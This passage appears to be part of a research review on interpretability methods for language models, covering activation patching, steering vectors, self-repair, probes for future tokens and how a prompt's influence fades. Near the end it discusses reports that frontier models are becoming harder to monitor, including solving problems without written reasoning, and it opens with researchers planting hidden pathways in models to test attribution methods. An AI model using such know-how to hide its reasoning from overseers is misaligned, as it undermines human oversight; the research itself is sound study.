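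A natural-looking edited state is not enough to attribute a response to that state. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which interventions had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the distance from the edited state to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway.

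A check on later layers worked better. It limits each neuron in those layers to the range seen in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural.

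In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. On one grammar task in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did when the interventions came from one method that searches for an effective direction. This suggests that ordinary patches are usually safer than optimized ones, though the check would miss unnatural combinations of in-range values.

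Steering vectors often fail the simpler test of whether they still work at the size of a natural change in the model's state. Shih and colleagues built vectors for two word tasks, changing present-tense verbs to past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. They defined the natural change as the difference between the states produced by prompts with correct examples and by prompts with shuffled ones. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and shrinking them to that length nearly eliminated their effects.

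The standard check is to add random directions of the same length. If these produce the same effect, it comes from the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies a stricter version to ablation in a vision model. Its random substitutes match the size and position of the original disturbance but not its relation to what the model computed.

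Random directions alone are a weak test. The table gives Shih and colleagues' results as a share of the effect of patching in the correct prompt's states at all later layers.

| Vector added, all of equal length | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Average natural change for the task | 0.61 | 0.09 |
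| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In both models, the task's vector beat the random direction. But in Qwen, a vector built for another task worked at least as well, so the effect there was not specific to the past tense. This is a reason to include directions taken from real states as well as random ones.

### Donors that differ in several ways

A donor state from a cheerful sailing story carries a topic, a mood, a tense and probably much else. If patching it in makes "harbor" more likely 20 tokens later, any of these could be the cause.

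Using several donor states can help separate the effect of a story's topic from that of its mood. The experimenter could take states from sailing stories and cooking stories, with the same mix of cheerful and gloomy stories in each group, then compare the two groups' average effects. Mood cannot produce a difference between these averages. If the effects vary widely among the sailing donors, some other property probably matters too.

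Hu and colleagues used donors in a similar way to check whether the vectors that repaired 16 of 37 wrong answers merely carried the letter of the right answer. The letter alone explains little of the effect, because vectors from other questions with the same correct letter repaired the same 37 failures in only 10 of 148 attempts, or 7 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for vectors from the matching question.

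Experimenters can also choose a donor whose properties predict different outcomes. In the puzzle experiment, Shih and colleagues inserted a real state that had the desired bit but came from a text with a different next step. The model applied the current move to the inserted bit 80 per cent of the time and reproduced the donor's next step 20 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the state supplied the bit and not a ready-made answer.

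Donor and recipient prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the way researchers corrupt a prompt can change their conclusions, and recommends swapping a few tokens for similar ones. One reason, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, is that their interaction term tends to shrink as the two prompts become more alike, so noising and denoising agree better. On the name task in GPT-2, the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings of attention heads was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names.

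### Later layers that compensate

Removing part of a language model often does less damage than that part's normal contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation for many individual attention heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reported that when ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the answer's margin was 0.97 logits higher than the heads' contributions implied. The remaining components accounted for 0.51 logits of that difference by contributing more to the answer.

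When a later component partly cancels what a state adds, the effect of removing the state differs from the state's direct contribution. Suppose a state adds 2.0 to a word's logit, and a later component normally subtracts 0.4 for each unit the state adds. Removing the state lowers the logit by 2.0 but also eliminates a subtraction of 0.8, so the net fall is 1.2. An ordinary patch correctly measures 1.2 as the effect of removing the state. Path patching with the later component frozen gives 2.0, the state's direct contribution. A paper needs to specify which it reports.

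Ahmad and colleagues used dose curves to test whether such compensation is a response to damage. A backup that switches on only after damage would produce a flat line followed by a bend, while a component that always opposes the signal would produce a straight line. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 later directions tested had a reliable slope, and the lines predicted the effects of intermediate doses fairly well. Of those 68 directions, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. Much of what looks like repair may therefore be ordinary opposition that weakens when the signal does.

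The pattern held only within the range of natural values, and the responses leveled off beyond it. The experiments measured only the answer token, so they do not show whether compensation grows or shrinks over the following text.

### Copies at other positions

A null result from patching one state doesn't show that the state's information is unimportant, because the model may have another copy elsewhere. In the sailing example, the later state and the states in the prompt both encode the topic. For four possible mechanisms, the table gives the probability of "harbor" in a sailing text after the experimenter replaces some of these states with ones from a cooking text.

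| States replaced | Model uses only the prompt | Model uses only the later state | Either copy is enough | Model needs both copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later state | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Prompt states | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Patching only the later state cannot show whether the model makes no use of that state or uses it only as a backup for the prompt states. Comparing all three rows distinguishes every case. The experimenter has to hold the later state at its original value while replacing the prompt states, because the model may otherwise recompute it from the replacements.

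Patching a state at a single layer can have little effect. In Shih and colleagues' word tasks, replacing the state at the last prompt token with the correct prompt's state at one layer had less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing it at all later layers. The rest of the prompt still contained shuffled examples, so later layers may have picked up the wrong task from them. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the all-layer patch includes the final layer, which directly determines the next token's probabilities.

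Testing every combination of positions is rarely practical, since even 100 positions form 4,950 pairs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, instead patched whole prefixes in models that tracked the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. They changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original states at one layer for every position up to a chosen point. In one of the two mechanisms they found, the prefix needed to affect the answer grew exponentially with depth, as the model combined information across longer and longer stretches. Patching only the first position would show a strong effect in early layers and none in later ones, even though the model was still using the information.

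A larger set can have a smaller effect. On the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 narrowed the gap between the names' logits by 3.7, compared with about 4.8 when they ablated only the 26 heads known to perform the task. With those 26 heads disabled, the others raised the wrong name's logit relative to the correct one's. The effect of a set has to be measured directly, because adding up the effects of single patches can give the wrong total.

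### Effects that depend on dose

Conclusions about steering can depend on the shape of the dose curve. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three shapes from steering one model toward different traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose and then collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate doses made performance worse and large doses produced a new stable behavior. For persistence and risk calibration, larger doses suppressed the model's usual behavior without replacing it. A test at only one dose could have suggested a benefit, a harm or no effect.

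Testing several doses within the natural range is usually best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and also measures the share of inputs that a vector moves the wrong way, which an average can hide. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) warns that a fitted slope depends on the chosen doses and becomes uninformative near a ceiling. Comparing the doses needed to reach the same effect avoids some of these problems.

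Researchers may still want to summarize the results with one regression line. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, prove that its slope has a causal meaning even if the true response is curved, provided the dose is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. With g(x) for the average outcome at dose x, the slope is

β = ∫ ω(x) g′(x) dx, where ω(x) = Cov(1{X ≥ x}, X) / Var(X).

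Here X is the randomly assigned dose, and 1{X ≥ x} is 1 when the dose is at least x and 0 otherwise. The weights ω are never negative and add up to one, so β is a weighted average of the curve's local slopes. If the response rises everywhere, β is positive. If there are only a few doses, straight lines between their average outcomes replace g.

The weights depend on which doses the researcher chose. Suppose half the runs get a dose of 0, a quarter get 1 and a quarter get 10, where 1 is the size of a natural change. The outcome rises by 0.2 between doses 0 and 1, then stays flat. The formula puts 92 per cent of the weight on the flat stretch between 1 and 10, so the fitted slope is only 0.016. This is a valid weighted average, but it is far below the slope of 0.2 within the natural range.

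Adding a squared term doesn't necessarily help. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that if the true curve isn't quadratic, the fitted curve can slope downward at large doses even when the true response always rises. With randomized doses, reporting the average outcome at each dose is safer.

The guarantee also weakens when the researcher has to use controls. If the variable of interest depends nonlinearly on the controls, some weights can be negative and the slope can have the wrong sign. Hidden states are highly nonlinear functions of the text, so this is a serious risk for regressions on recorded states, but randomly assigned interventions avoid it.

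### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

When a steering vector succeeds, an early layer may have converted it into something that persists by itself, such as a representation of the task. Or the vector may have stayed in place while later layers kept responding to it. It can stay in place because each layer adds its output to the state it receives instead of replacing that state.

Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. The subtraction removed the vector but left any changes the layers in between had made because of it. If those layers had converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, its effect on the answer should have survived.

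The researchers built eight vectors for each of two models, using four word tasks, and kept the seven per model that had a clear effect. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector early eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect remained only when they waited to subtract the vector until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen, which has 28 blocks (layers), or blocks 18 to 25 in Llama, which has 32. By then, comparison vectors unrelated to the task had also begun to affect the answer, so the remaining effect is weak evidence of a lasting task representation.

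The result is evidence against the idea that these vectors quickly set up a self-sustaining state. It may not apply to smaller, more natural edits, and the edited bit in the puzzle did influence several later steps. The test also followed the effect only through layers at a single position, not through later text.

A similar test could follow an effect through text. The experimenter would disturb the state at position t, run the model over ten fixed tokens, then restore the original keys and values at position t in the cache and measure the response at position t + 20. If the response remained, the positions in between must have carried the effect forward. If it disappeared, it depended on later positions continuing to attend to position t. The test would need little extra computation, because the undisturbed run has already produced the keys and values to restore.

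## What probes for future tokens show

Much of the published evidence on lookahead in language models comes from studies that record hidden states and train a probe to predict what the model writes later. These studies don't intervene on the model, so none of them measures an impulse response. The distances they report range from two tokens to a whole response. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the probes had different targets and the researchers compared them with different baselines.

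### A local projection without an identified shock

To train a probe at distance k, a researcher runs the model over many texts and saves the hidden state sₜ from one layer, together with the token k positions later. A linear probe turns the state into a probability for every token v in the vocabulary:

P(xₜ₊ₖ = v) = softmax(Wₖsₜ + bₖ)ᵥ.

Language models use softmax to turn logits into probabilities. The researcher adjusts the weights Wₖ and bₖ to give the actual tokens as much probability as possible, then measures how often the probe's top guess, or any of its top five, is right on new texts. Each distance usually has its own weights.

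Probing closely resembles a local projection, except that a probe has no identified disturbance. It uses all the natural variation in the state, which comes from the earlier text. As with the sailing and cooking prompts, a probe can succeed even where the state has no effect on the later word.

Accuracy also measures something different from the size of a response. In a regression with one variable x, the share of the outcome's variance that x explains is

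R² = β²Var(x) / Var(y).

Suppose y has variance 1. A feature with slope 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in ordinary text explains 4 per cent of that variance. A feature with slope 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 explains 25 per cent. The second is much easier to find with a probe, although changing the first by one unit has four times the effect on y.

How the later tokens are chosen also affects how to interpret a probe's accuracy. If the model always picks its most probable token, the text so far determines everything it will write, so a perfect decoder with access to the whole cache would be right at every distance. Any fall in accuracy with distance then reflects the limits of a single state and of the probe. If the model samples its tokens instead, part of the fall comes from the randomness of sampling.

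### Predicting the exact token

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) did the best-known early work in *Future Lens*, using GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. They tested distances 2 to 4, counting the next token as distance 1. Their most successful method used the model itself as the decoder. They inserted one hidden state into a prompt made of ten vectors instead of words, and trained those vectors to make the model's output match what it would have written in the original context. At distance 2, this recovered the model's own prediction more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies.

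These numbers overstate how much a typical hidden state reveals about later tokens, for two reasons. First, the test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors easy text. Accuracy was 26 per cent where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent where it was above 90 per cent. Second, the decoder also received the true tokens in between. To predict the fourth token, it had the hidden state and the first three tokens, and those tokens alone often suggest the fourth.

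The linear probes in the same study took only the hidden state as input. In a middle layer, their accuracy at distance 2 was about 25 per cent, just five points above the word-pair baseline. The gap between 25 and 48 per cent might mean that the state contains information a linear probe can't extract, or that the extra token and the rest of the model supplied the answer. Running the same decoder with the same intervening tokens but an unrelated hidden state would help to distinguish these explanations.

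Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested longer distances on reasoning text. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer. One network covers all eight distances, and an added vector specifies the distance. They applied the probe to 12 tasks, from commonsense questions to competition mathematics, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same tasks.

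For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy declined at greater distances, except on tasks such as counting digits, where the written reasoning follows a fixed pattern. A probe can learn that pattern, so its success eight tokens ahead on these tasks is poor evidence of planning. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, which, unlike the smaller model, had no task-specific training.

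The clearest result for ordinary text is a control experiment in Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They had three models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of public text, always choosing the most probable token. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each number of tokens ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at 8 tokens ahead it was no better than guessing the most common tokens, at any layer in any model. The same kind of probe could recover an upcoming rhyme word at about that distance, so the limit is not a general property of the models' hidden states.

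The confidence intervals in this experiment are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that about 21,000 test tokens from 200 passages are independent. Even if the intervals were 2.5 times as wide, they would extend only about one percentage point on each side. The small amount of training data is a more serious concern. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has about 410 million weights, but 1,000 training passages of this length provide only about 100,000 examples. A probe trained on more data might predict tokens somewhat further ahead.

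### Predicting answers, lengths and paragraphs

Probes for broader properties of the text often succeed much further ahead. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded hidden states after the model had read the prompt but before it wrote anything. They trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the coming response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, which of four animals would appear in a story, and whether the answer would be correct. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the versions of those models not trained for chat.

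For the Qwen2-7B chat model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.85 for length and 0.82 for the number of steps. When the researchers trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. The probe's performance therefore depended partly on the dataset, though a substantial part carried over.

Dong and colleagues count any prediction clearly better than chance as evidence of planning. Under the stricter definition used here, such a prediction shows only that the model's internal states contain information about its later output. A person who read only the prompts could also guess that a request for an essay will get a longer response than a request for a synonym, or that a hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe that beats chance may be relying on the same cues in the prompt rather than on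 anything the model has prepared.

Xu and colleagues found that early hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning well on two tasks, Parity and Subsum. In both, the model works through the input item by item, so longer inputs lead to longer reasoning and the probe needs only the length of the input. The prediction was much less reliable on a third task, Cycle, in which the model follows links between points until it has traced a path whose length does not depend on the size of the input.

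Their probe for final answers shows a similar division. In the parity task, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. One more occurrence reverses the answer, so a state can encode the running count perfectly without containing the final answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 at the three steps before the last digit, where guessing gives 0.50. Once the model had counted the last digit, the average probability jumped to 0.97. Qwen3-32B showed the same jump, to 0.94.

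This is good evidence that the model did not have the answer early. But these models score near chance on Parity when they have to answer without written reasoning, and a model cannot store an answer it cannot compute. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model looks ahead on tasks that are easier for it.

On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the probe found some information about the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a gist, because on almost every task the early probe was less accurate than the model was when asked to answer immediately. They could still use the gist to decide when to skip reasoning. If the probe was very confident after five tokens, they had Qwen3-32B answer directly. This skipped the reasoning on 16.2 per cent of the commonsense questions and none of the Parity problems, and lowered average accuracy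 over all the tasks by only 0.03 percentage points.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode whole paragraphs from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B at the blank line before each paragraph. They used two decoders. One transplanted the states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. The other used a linear map to convert the states into a summary vector, which a separate program turned into text. The researchers compared the results with "cheat" baselines, in which the model received only the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

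| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states transplanted into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map to a summary vector | 0.55 |
| Full original context, written again | 0.82 |

The hidden states were thus about as informative as the first five tokens. This comparison measures how much information the states hold, not how far ahead it reaches, since five tokens that name the subject can reveal a lot about the end of a paragraph. The information was mostly about the subject. The linear map produced text that was in at least a related general domain 76 per cent of the time, but that shared moderately specific details only 3 per cent of the time. A similar probe for the outline of the whole document did worse and rarely recovered more than the general topic.

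In a related experiment on Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues transplanted states from successive positions, moving from the end of one paragraph into the next, which was on a different topic. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the generated text's similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model concentrates on the current paragraph. But a transplanted state mainly shows what the model would write next, so even if the model had stored the second topic for later use, a state from the middle of the first paragraph would probably still produce more of the first paragraph.

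### Why the reported horizons differ

The measured horizon can grow from a few tokens to hundreds just by changing what the probe predicts. Suppose half of all texts are about sailing and a hidden state encodes the topic perfectly. Each token has a 3 per cent chance of being a nautical word in the sailing texts and a 0.1 per cent chance in the others. At distance 8, the five most likely tokens are "the", a comma and other common tokens whatever the topic, so the probe's top-five accuracy is no better than the word-frequency baseline. But a second probe, trained on the same state to predict whether the next 200 tokens contain any nautical word, would be right about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing "yes".

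This may explain much of the difference between Ma and Rui's result and those of Dong and colleagues. A measure based on log-probabilities, rather than the top five guesses, would detect the topic in both cases.

A probe's apparent success can also depend on the baseline. A linear probe that is right 25 per cent of the time at distance 2 looks impressive compared with always guessing the most common token, but much less so compared with the 20 per cent that Pal and colleagues' word-pair baseline achieved. A baseline should receive all the information a decoder could get without the hidden state, which may include the prompt, the intervening tokens and any choice the model has already made.

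A larger probe can extract information stored in a more complicated form, but it can also compute the target itself, and the two effects are hard to separate. If a hidden state encodes "capital" and "Italy", a powerful probe that has learned geography can produce "Rome" whether or not the model has done so. Pochinkov and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method. Dong and colleagues tried probes with between 1 and 1,024 hidden units and found that accuracy stopped improving before 128 units on every task. Their results are therefore less likely to depend on a large probe, but even a small probe can learn that long questions get long answers.

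The difference between commonsense questions and Parity suggests that the task matters too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports the strongest contrast, using a measure it presents as an alternative to probing.

### Whether mutual information avoids these problems

The mutual information between two variables A and B is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent and grows as knowing one makes the other more predictable. Hidden states have too many dimensions for a direct estimate, so *Internal Planning in Language Models* first compresses them. One neural network assigns each set of states to one of a limited number of codes, and a second is trained to reconstruct the states from the code. The paper then counts how often each pair of codes occurs together. In each pair, one code summarizes everything the model computed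 while reading the prompt, and the other summarizes the final-layer state that produces a given later token.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on each task. For strings from an artificial grammar, the mutual information at distance 11 was about one fifth of its value for the next token. In the path-finding task, the model read a list of links and then wrote a route between two points. The mutual information remained high along the route, and on short routes the prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backward from the goal, or that there is less uncertainty about the point next to the goal.

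They describe the method as "free from confounding caused by learned probes". This is true in a narrow sense. The compression network learns to reconstruct hidden states and never sees which future token it should predict, so it can't itself learn to map "Italy" to "Rome". The method still has several of the other problems that probes have.

Mutual information does not distinguish an effect from a common cause. In the sailing and cooking example, the hidden state and the word "harbor" share 0.21 bits, although replacing the state changes nothing. This ambiguity especially affects the code for the prompt, because that code summarizes states that encode the whole problem.

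Compression can also remove shared information, and it can never add any. A network trained to reconstruct the states tends to preserve whatever varies most, so it may discard a small signal about a distant token. Low mutual information after compression is therefore no better evidence that the signal is absent than a failed probe is.

Small samples create the opposite error. If two independent variables have K codes each, the mutual information estimated from N samples is too high by roughly (K − 1)²/(2N) nats (natural-log units). With 64 codes and 10,000 samples, the excess is 0.20. It is similar at every distance, so it could be mistaken for information that persists however far ahead one measures. The researchers analyze this error and provide a corrected estimate.

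Finally, the published curves show each value as a fraction of the largest value in the same experiment. A task with 0.02 bits of mutual information at every position would therefore have a flat line at 1, while a task that fell from 1 bit to 0.2 would seem to have less lasting information. The researchers say that only trends within one setting are meaningful, and that they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Readers can still contrast a falling curve with a rising one, but they cannot compare the curves' heights.

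The same study also tested whether the model represents routes it doesn't take. Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. On short routes, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy. On long routes, where the model solved only 60 per cent of problems, the ratio was 1.45. Ruling out the points on the chosen route would help identify the decoy as much as the unused route, so that alone wouldn't explain the difference. But the model has to process the links of both correct routes to find either, so the result doesn't show that it considered the second as an option.

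### Reconstructing a target by elimination

Sion used a probe to study routes a model did not choose, and found that a decoder can appear to read a route while inferring it from something else. In each problem, Gemma-4-31B read rules describing two branching paths and chose between actions A and B. The probe then had to name the second point on the unchosen path from the hidden state just before the answer.

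An earlier version of the task asked for the end of the unchosen path. In all 300 trial problems, this was the point with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have found it by comparing numbers. Sion changed the target before recording any hidden states.

The main test used 293 pairs of related problems and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right on both. The probe succeeded on 2.0 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected from random guessing. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's visible choice succeeded on 19.5 per cent. Further checks suggested that the probe itself was at fault, because it could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt.

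Sion then gave the probe a better way to recognize the labels, by comparing the state with the model's own hidden states at the places where each label appeared. Success rose to 68.8 per cent of pairs, but this does not necessarily mean that the model represents the path not taken. There were only two points at that level, one on each path, so the probe may have identified the point on the chosen path and then named the other one. A control that did this succeeded on 81.8 per cent.

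The next version used matched pairs of problems that ruled this out. The two problems in each pair had the same correct choice and candidate labels. They differed only in which of the unchosen path's two possible continuations led to a reward and which led to a dead end. The rules that differed came after the places where the probe read the candidates, so the candidates' hidden states were bit-for-bit identical in both problems. A decoder that used only the choice and the candidates had to give the same answer to both, so it would be right exactly half the time.

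With this design, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.0 to 55.7. The same probe picked out a point on the chosen path from 12 candidates 88.6 per cent of the time, so it was not simply too weak to read the states. When the differing rules came earlier in the prompt, so that the candidates' own hidden states could reflect them, accuracy on the unchosen path rose to 70.3 per cent. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks a representation of the unchosen path. If the true accuracy were 52 per cent, even a new test with about 600 families of problems would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of distinguishing that from chance.

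Sion also corrected a statistical error in the matched-pair test before collecting the data. Sion had first assumed that a probe without any information would get both members of a pair right a quarter of the time. But such a probe might tend to give opposite answers to the two members, and because the correct answers are also opposite, it would then get both right on half the pairs by luck. In a simulation of this case, the original test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced it with a test that compares the accuracy of single answers with 50 per cent.

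### Controls for a lookahead probe

Most of the controls below need no new technique, and several use the same recorded states.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Predict the target from the prompt's text and any visible choice, without a hidden state | The prompt or the choice gives the target away |
| Guess from word and word-pair frequencies at each distance | The target is a common token |
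| Give the decoder the same intervening tokens but an unrelated hidden state | The intervening tokens reveal the target |
| Train the same probe on shuffled targets | The probe has memorized its training data |
| Predict a related item first, then infer the target from it | The probe works by elimination |
| Use matched prompts that differ only in the target | Something else that usually accompanies the target explains the score |
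| Ask the probe for something the state should contain | A failure is due to a weak probe |
| Hold out whole families of prompts and test on a second dataset | The result depends on near-duplicates or on one dataset |

The baselines should get as much tuning as the probe. In Sion's experiments, a baseline with the same number of parameters as the probe got 40.3 per cent of pairs right, while a better-designed linear one got 57.1 per cent. Comparing the probe only with the weaker baseline would have made its advantage look more than twice as large.

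Even a probe that passes every control is evidence of information, not of influence.

### Larger models

The models in these studies have about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and most are open. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

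One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such students up to about 6 minutes. Xu and colleagues found early information about answers mainly on tasks that a model can do without extended reasoning. If the same holds for frontier models, many more tasks now fall into that group, and horizons measured on Qwen3-32B could greatly underestimate those of frontier models.

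The institute's result does not measure a horizon, because a model that answers immediately begins its answer at distance 1, however much computation came before it. To test whether these models also encode answers in advance, someone with access to their hidden states would have to let them reason in writing and probe the states at the end of the prompt for the answer, thousands of tokens before it appears.

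## How fast influence fades with distance

The best evidence on how quickly influence fades comes from experiments that change the prompt and keep the text after it the same. In small trained models, the effect on later hidden states falls to roughly a quarter of its size each time the distance grows tenfold. Researchers know much less about how the effect of changing a single hidden state fades. Probes cannot show how quickly a hidden state's influence fades, because they measure what the state contains.

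### Two prompts and one continuation

Xiang gave models pairs of prompts followed by the same human-written continuation and measured the difference between the two hidden states at each distance, up to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The prompts in a pair differed in one word, in phrasing, in language (English or French) or completely. The main experiments used 100 pairs of each kind, with eight continuations per pair. The models came from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and had at most 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training.

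Xiang summarizes the curve for each layer by the exponent α in h^(−α), where h is the number of tokens since the end of the prompt. With α = 1, doubling the distance halves the difference between the states. With α = 0.6, it reduces the difference by 34 per cent, and with α = 0.2, by only 13 per cent.

### Dilution and relay

Xiang attributes the effect's fading to dilution. The cache still holds every token of the prompt, but a position h tokens after a prompt of P tokens can attend to P + h positions. If it attended to all of them equally, the prompt would get P/(P + h) of its attention. For a 28-token prompt, that is 74 per cent at a distance of 10 tokens, 22 per cent at 100 and 3 per cent at 1,000.

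A second process, relay, slows the decline. Positions just after the prompt pick up some of its content, and later positions can attend to them as well as to the prompt. Relay cannot occur in the first layer, because the continuation's token vectors are still identical in the two runs when they enter that layer.

Xiang combines the two processes in a simplified model with uniform attention. Let dₗ(h) be the difference after layer l, with d₀ = 0, and let gₗ be the strength with which layer l passes the difference on. Then

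dₗ(h) = dₗ₋₁(h) + gₗ/(P + h) × [P + dₗ₋₁(1) + … + dₗ₋₁(h)].

The P in the brackets is the prompt's direct contribution, and the sum after it is the relay. Setting P = 28 and g = 0.66 in the first two layers is close to Xiang's fit for an untrained Pythia model with a billion parameters. With these values, the relay sum in layer 2 is 5.6 at a distance of 10 tokens and 66 at 1,000, more than twice the direct contribution. Between those distances, the total falls as if α were 0.72 in layer 1 and 0.57 in layer 2, compared with the 0.73 and 0.57 that Xiang measured. The layer 2 match is weaker evidence because Xiang fitted g to the same curves, whereas the layer 1 exponent depends only on the length of the prompt.

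### A bound too loose to test

Xiang also proves a bound for real transformers, under mild conditions on the sizes of their internal values. In a model with L layers, the difference after the last layer is at most

C × P × (L + ln h)^(L−1) / h,

where C depends on the network but not on the prompt or the distance. This has essentially the same form as the bound in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. It implies that if the text is long enough, the prompt's direct effect on the next token becomes negligible once the text in between is fixed. The effect over many tokens could still be large, because the bounds for successive tokens add up to a total that grows without limit.

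The bound is too loose to constrain trained models at the lengths Xiang measured. One reason is that trained attention is far from uniform, so the proof has to allow for heads that strongly favor the prompt. It limits the prompt's share of attention to P × e^Δ / h, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores at the reading position. In the first three layers of a trained 160-million-parameter Pythia, the typical gap is 17 or 18, so e^Δ is more than 10 million. With a 28-token prompt, the limit stays above 100 per cent for at least the first 280 million tokens.

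The logarithms also make the bound very loose. That model has 12 layers, and even with C and P both set to 1, the bound at 1,024 tokens is about 10¹¹. A typical hidden state at the end of the model has a length of about 120, so the bound allows any difference that could plausibly occur. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents measured in trained models.

### Training makes the prompt fade faster

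The table gives α averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair.

| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

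In the trained models, most layers after the first two have exponents between about 0.55 and 0.7. Untrained models, whose weights are random, have much lower exponents in their deep layers. In those layers, relay hardly fades and accounts for nearly all of the difference that remains at long distances. In the smaller Pythia, relay began to weaken between 0.3 billion and 1 billion tokens into training, and the exponents rose at the same time.

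By the end of training, the two routes are harder to separate. In the deep layers of that model, the direct part has an exponent of about 0.4 and the relay part about 0.2, but their sum has an exponent of about 0.6. The sum fades faster than either part because the two point in partly opposite directions at long distances and cancel. The sum's rate of fading therefore doesn't show how fast each route weakens.

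To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores for prompt tokens by an amount that grew with distance. In the last layer of the untrained model, α fell from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.25, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16 per cent. An equally strong boost to the scores for the start of the continuation lowered α only to 0.53. These results are good evidence that dilution is a major cause, although the altered model no longer works quite as it was trained to.

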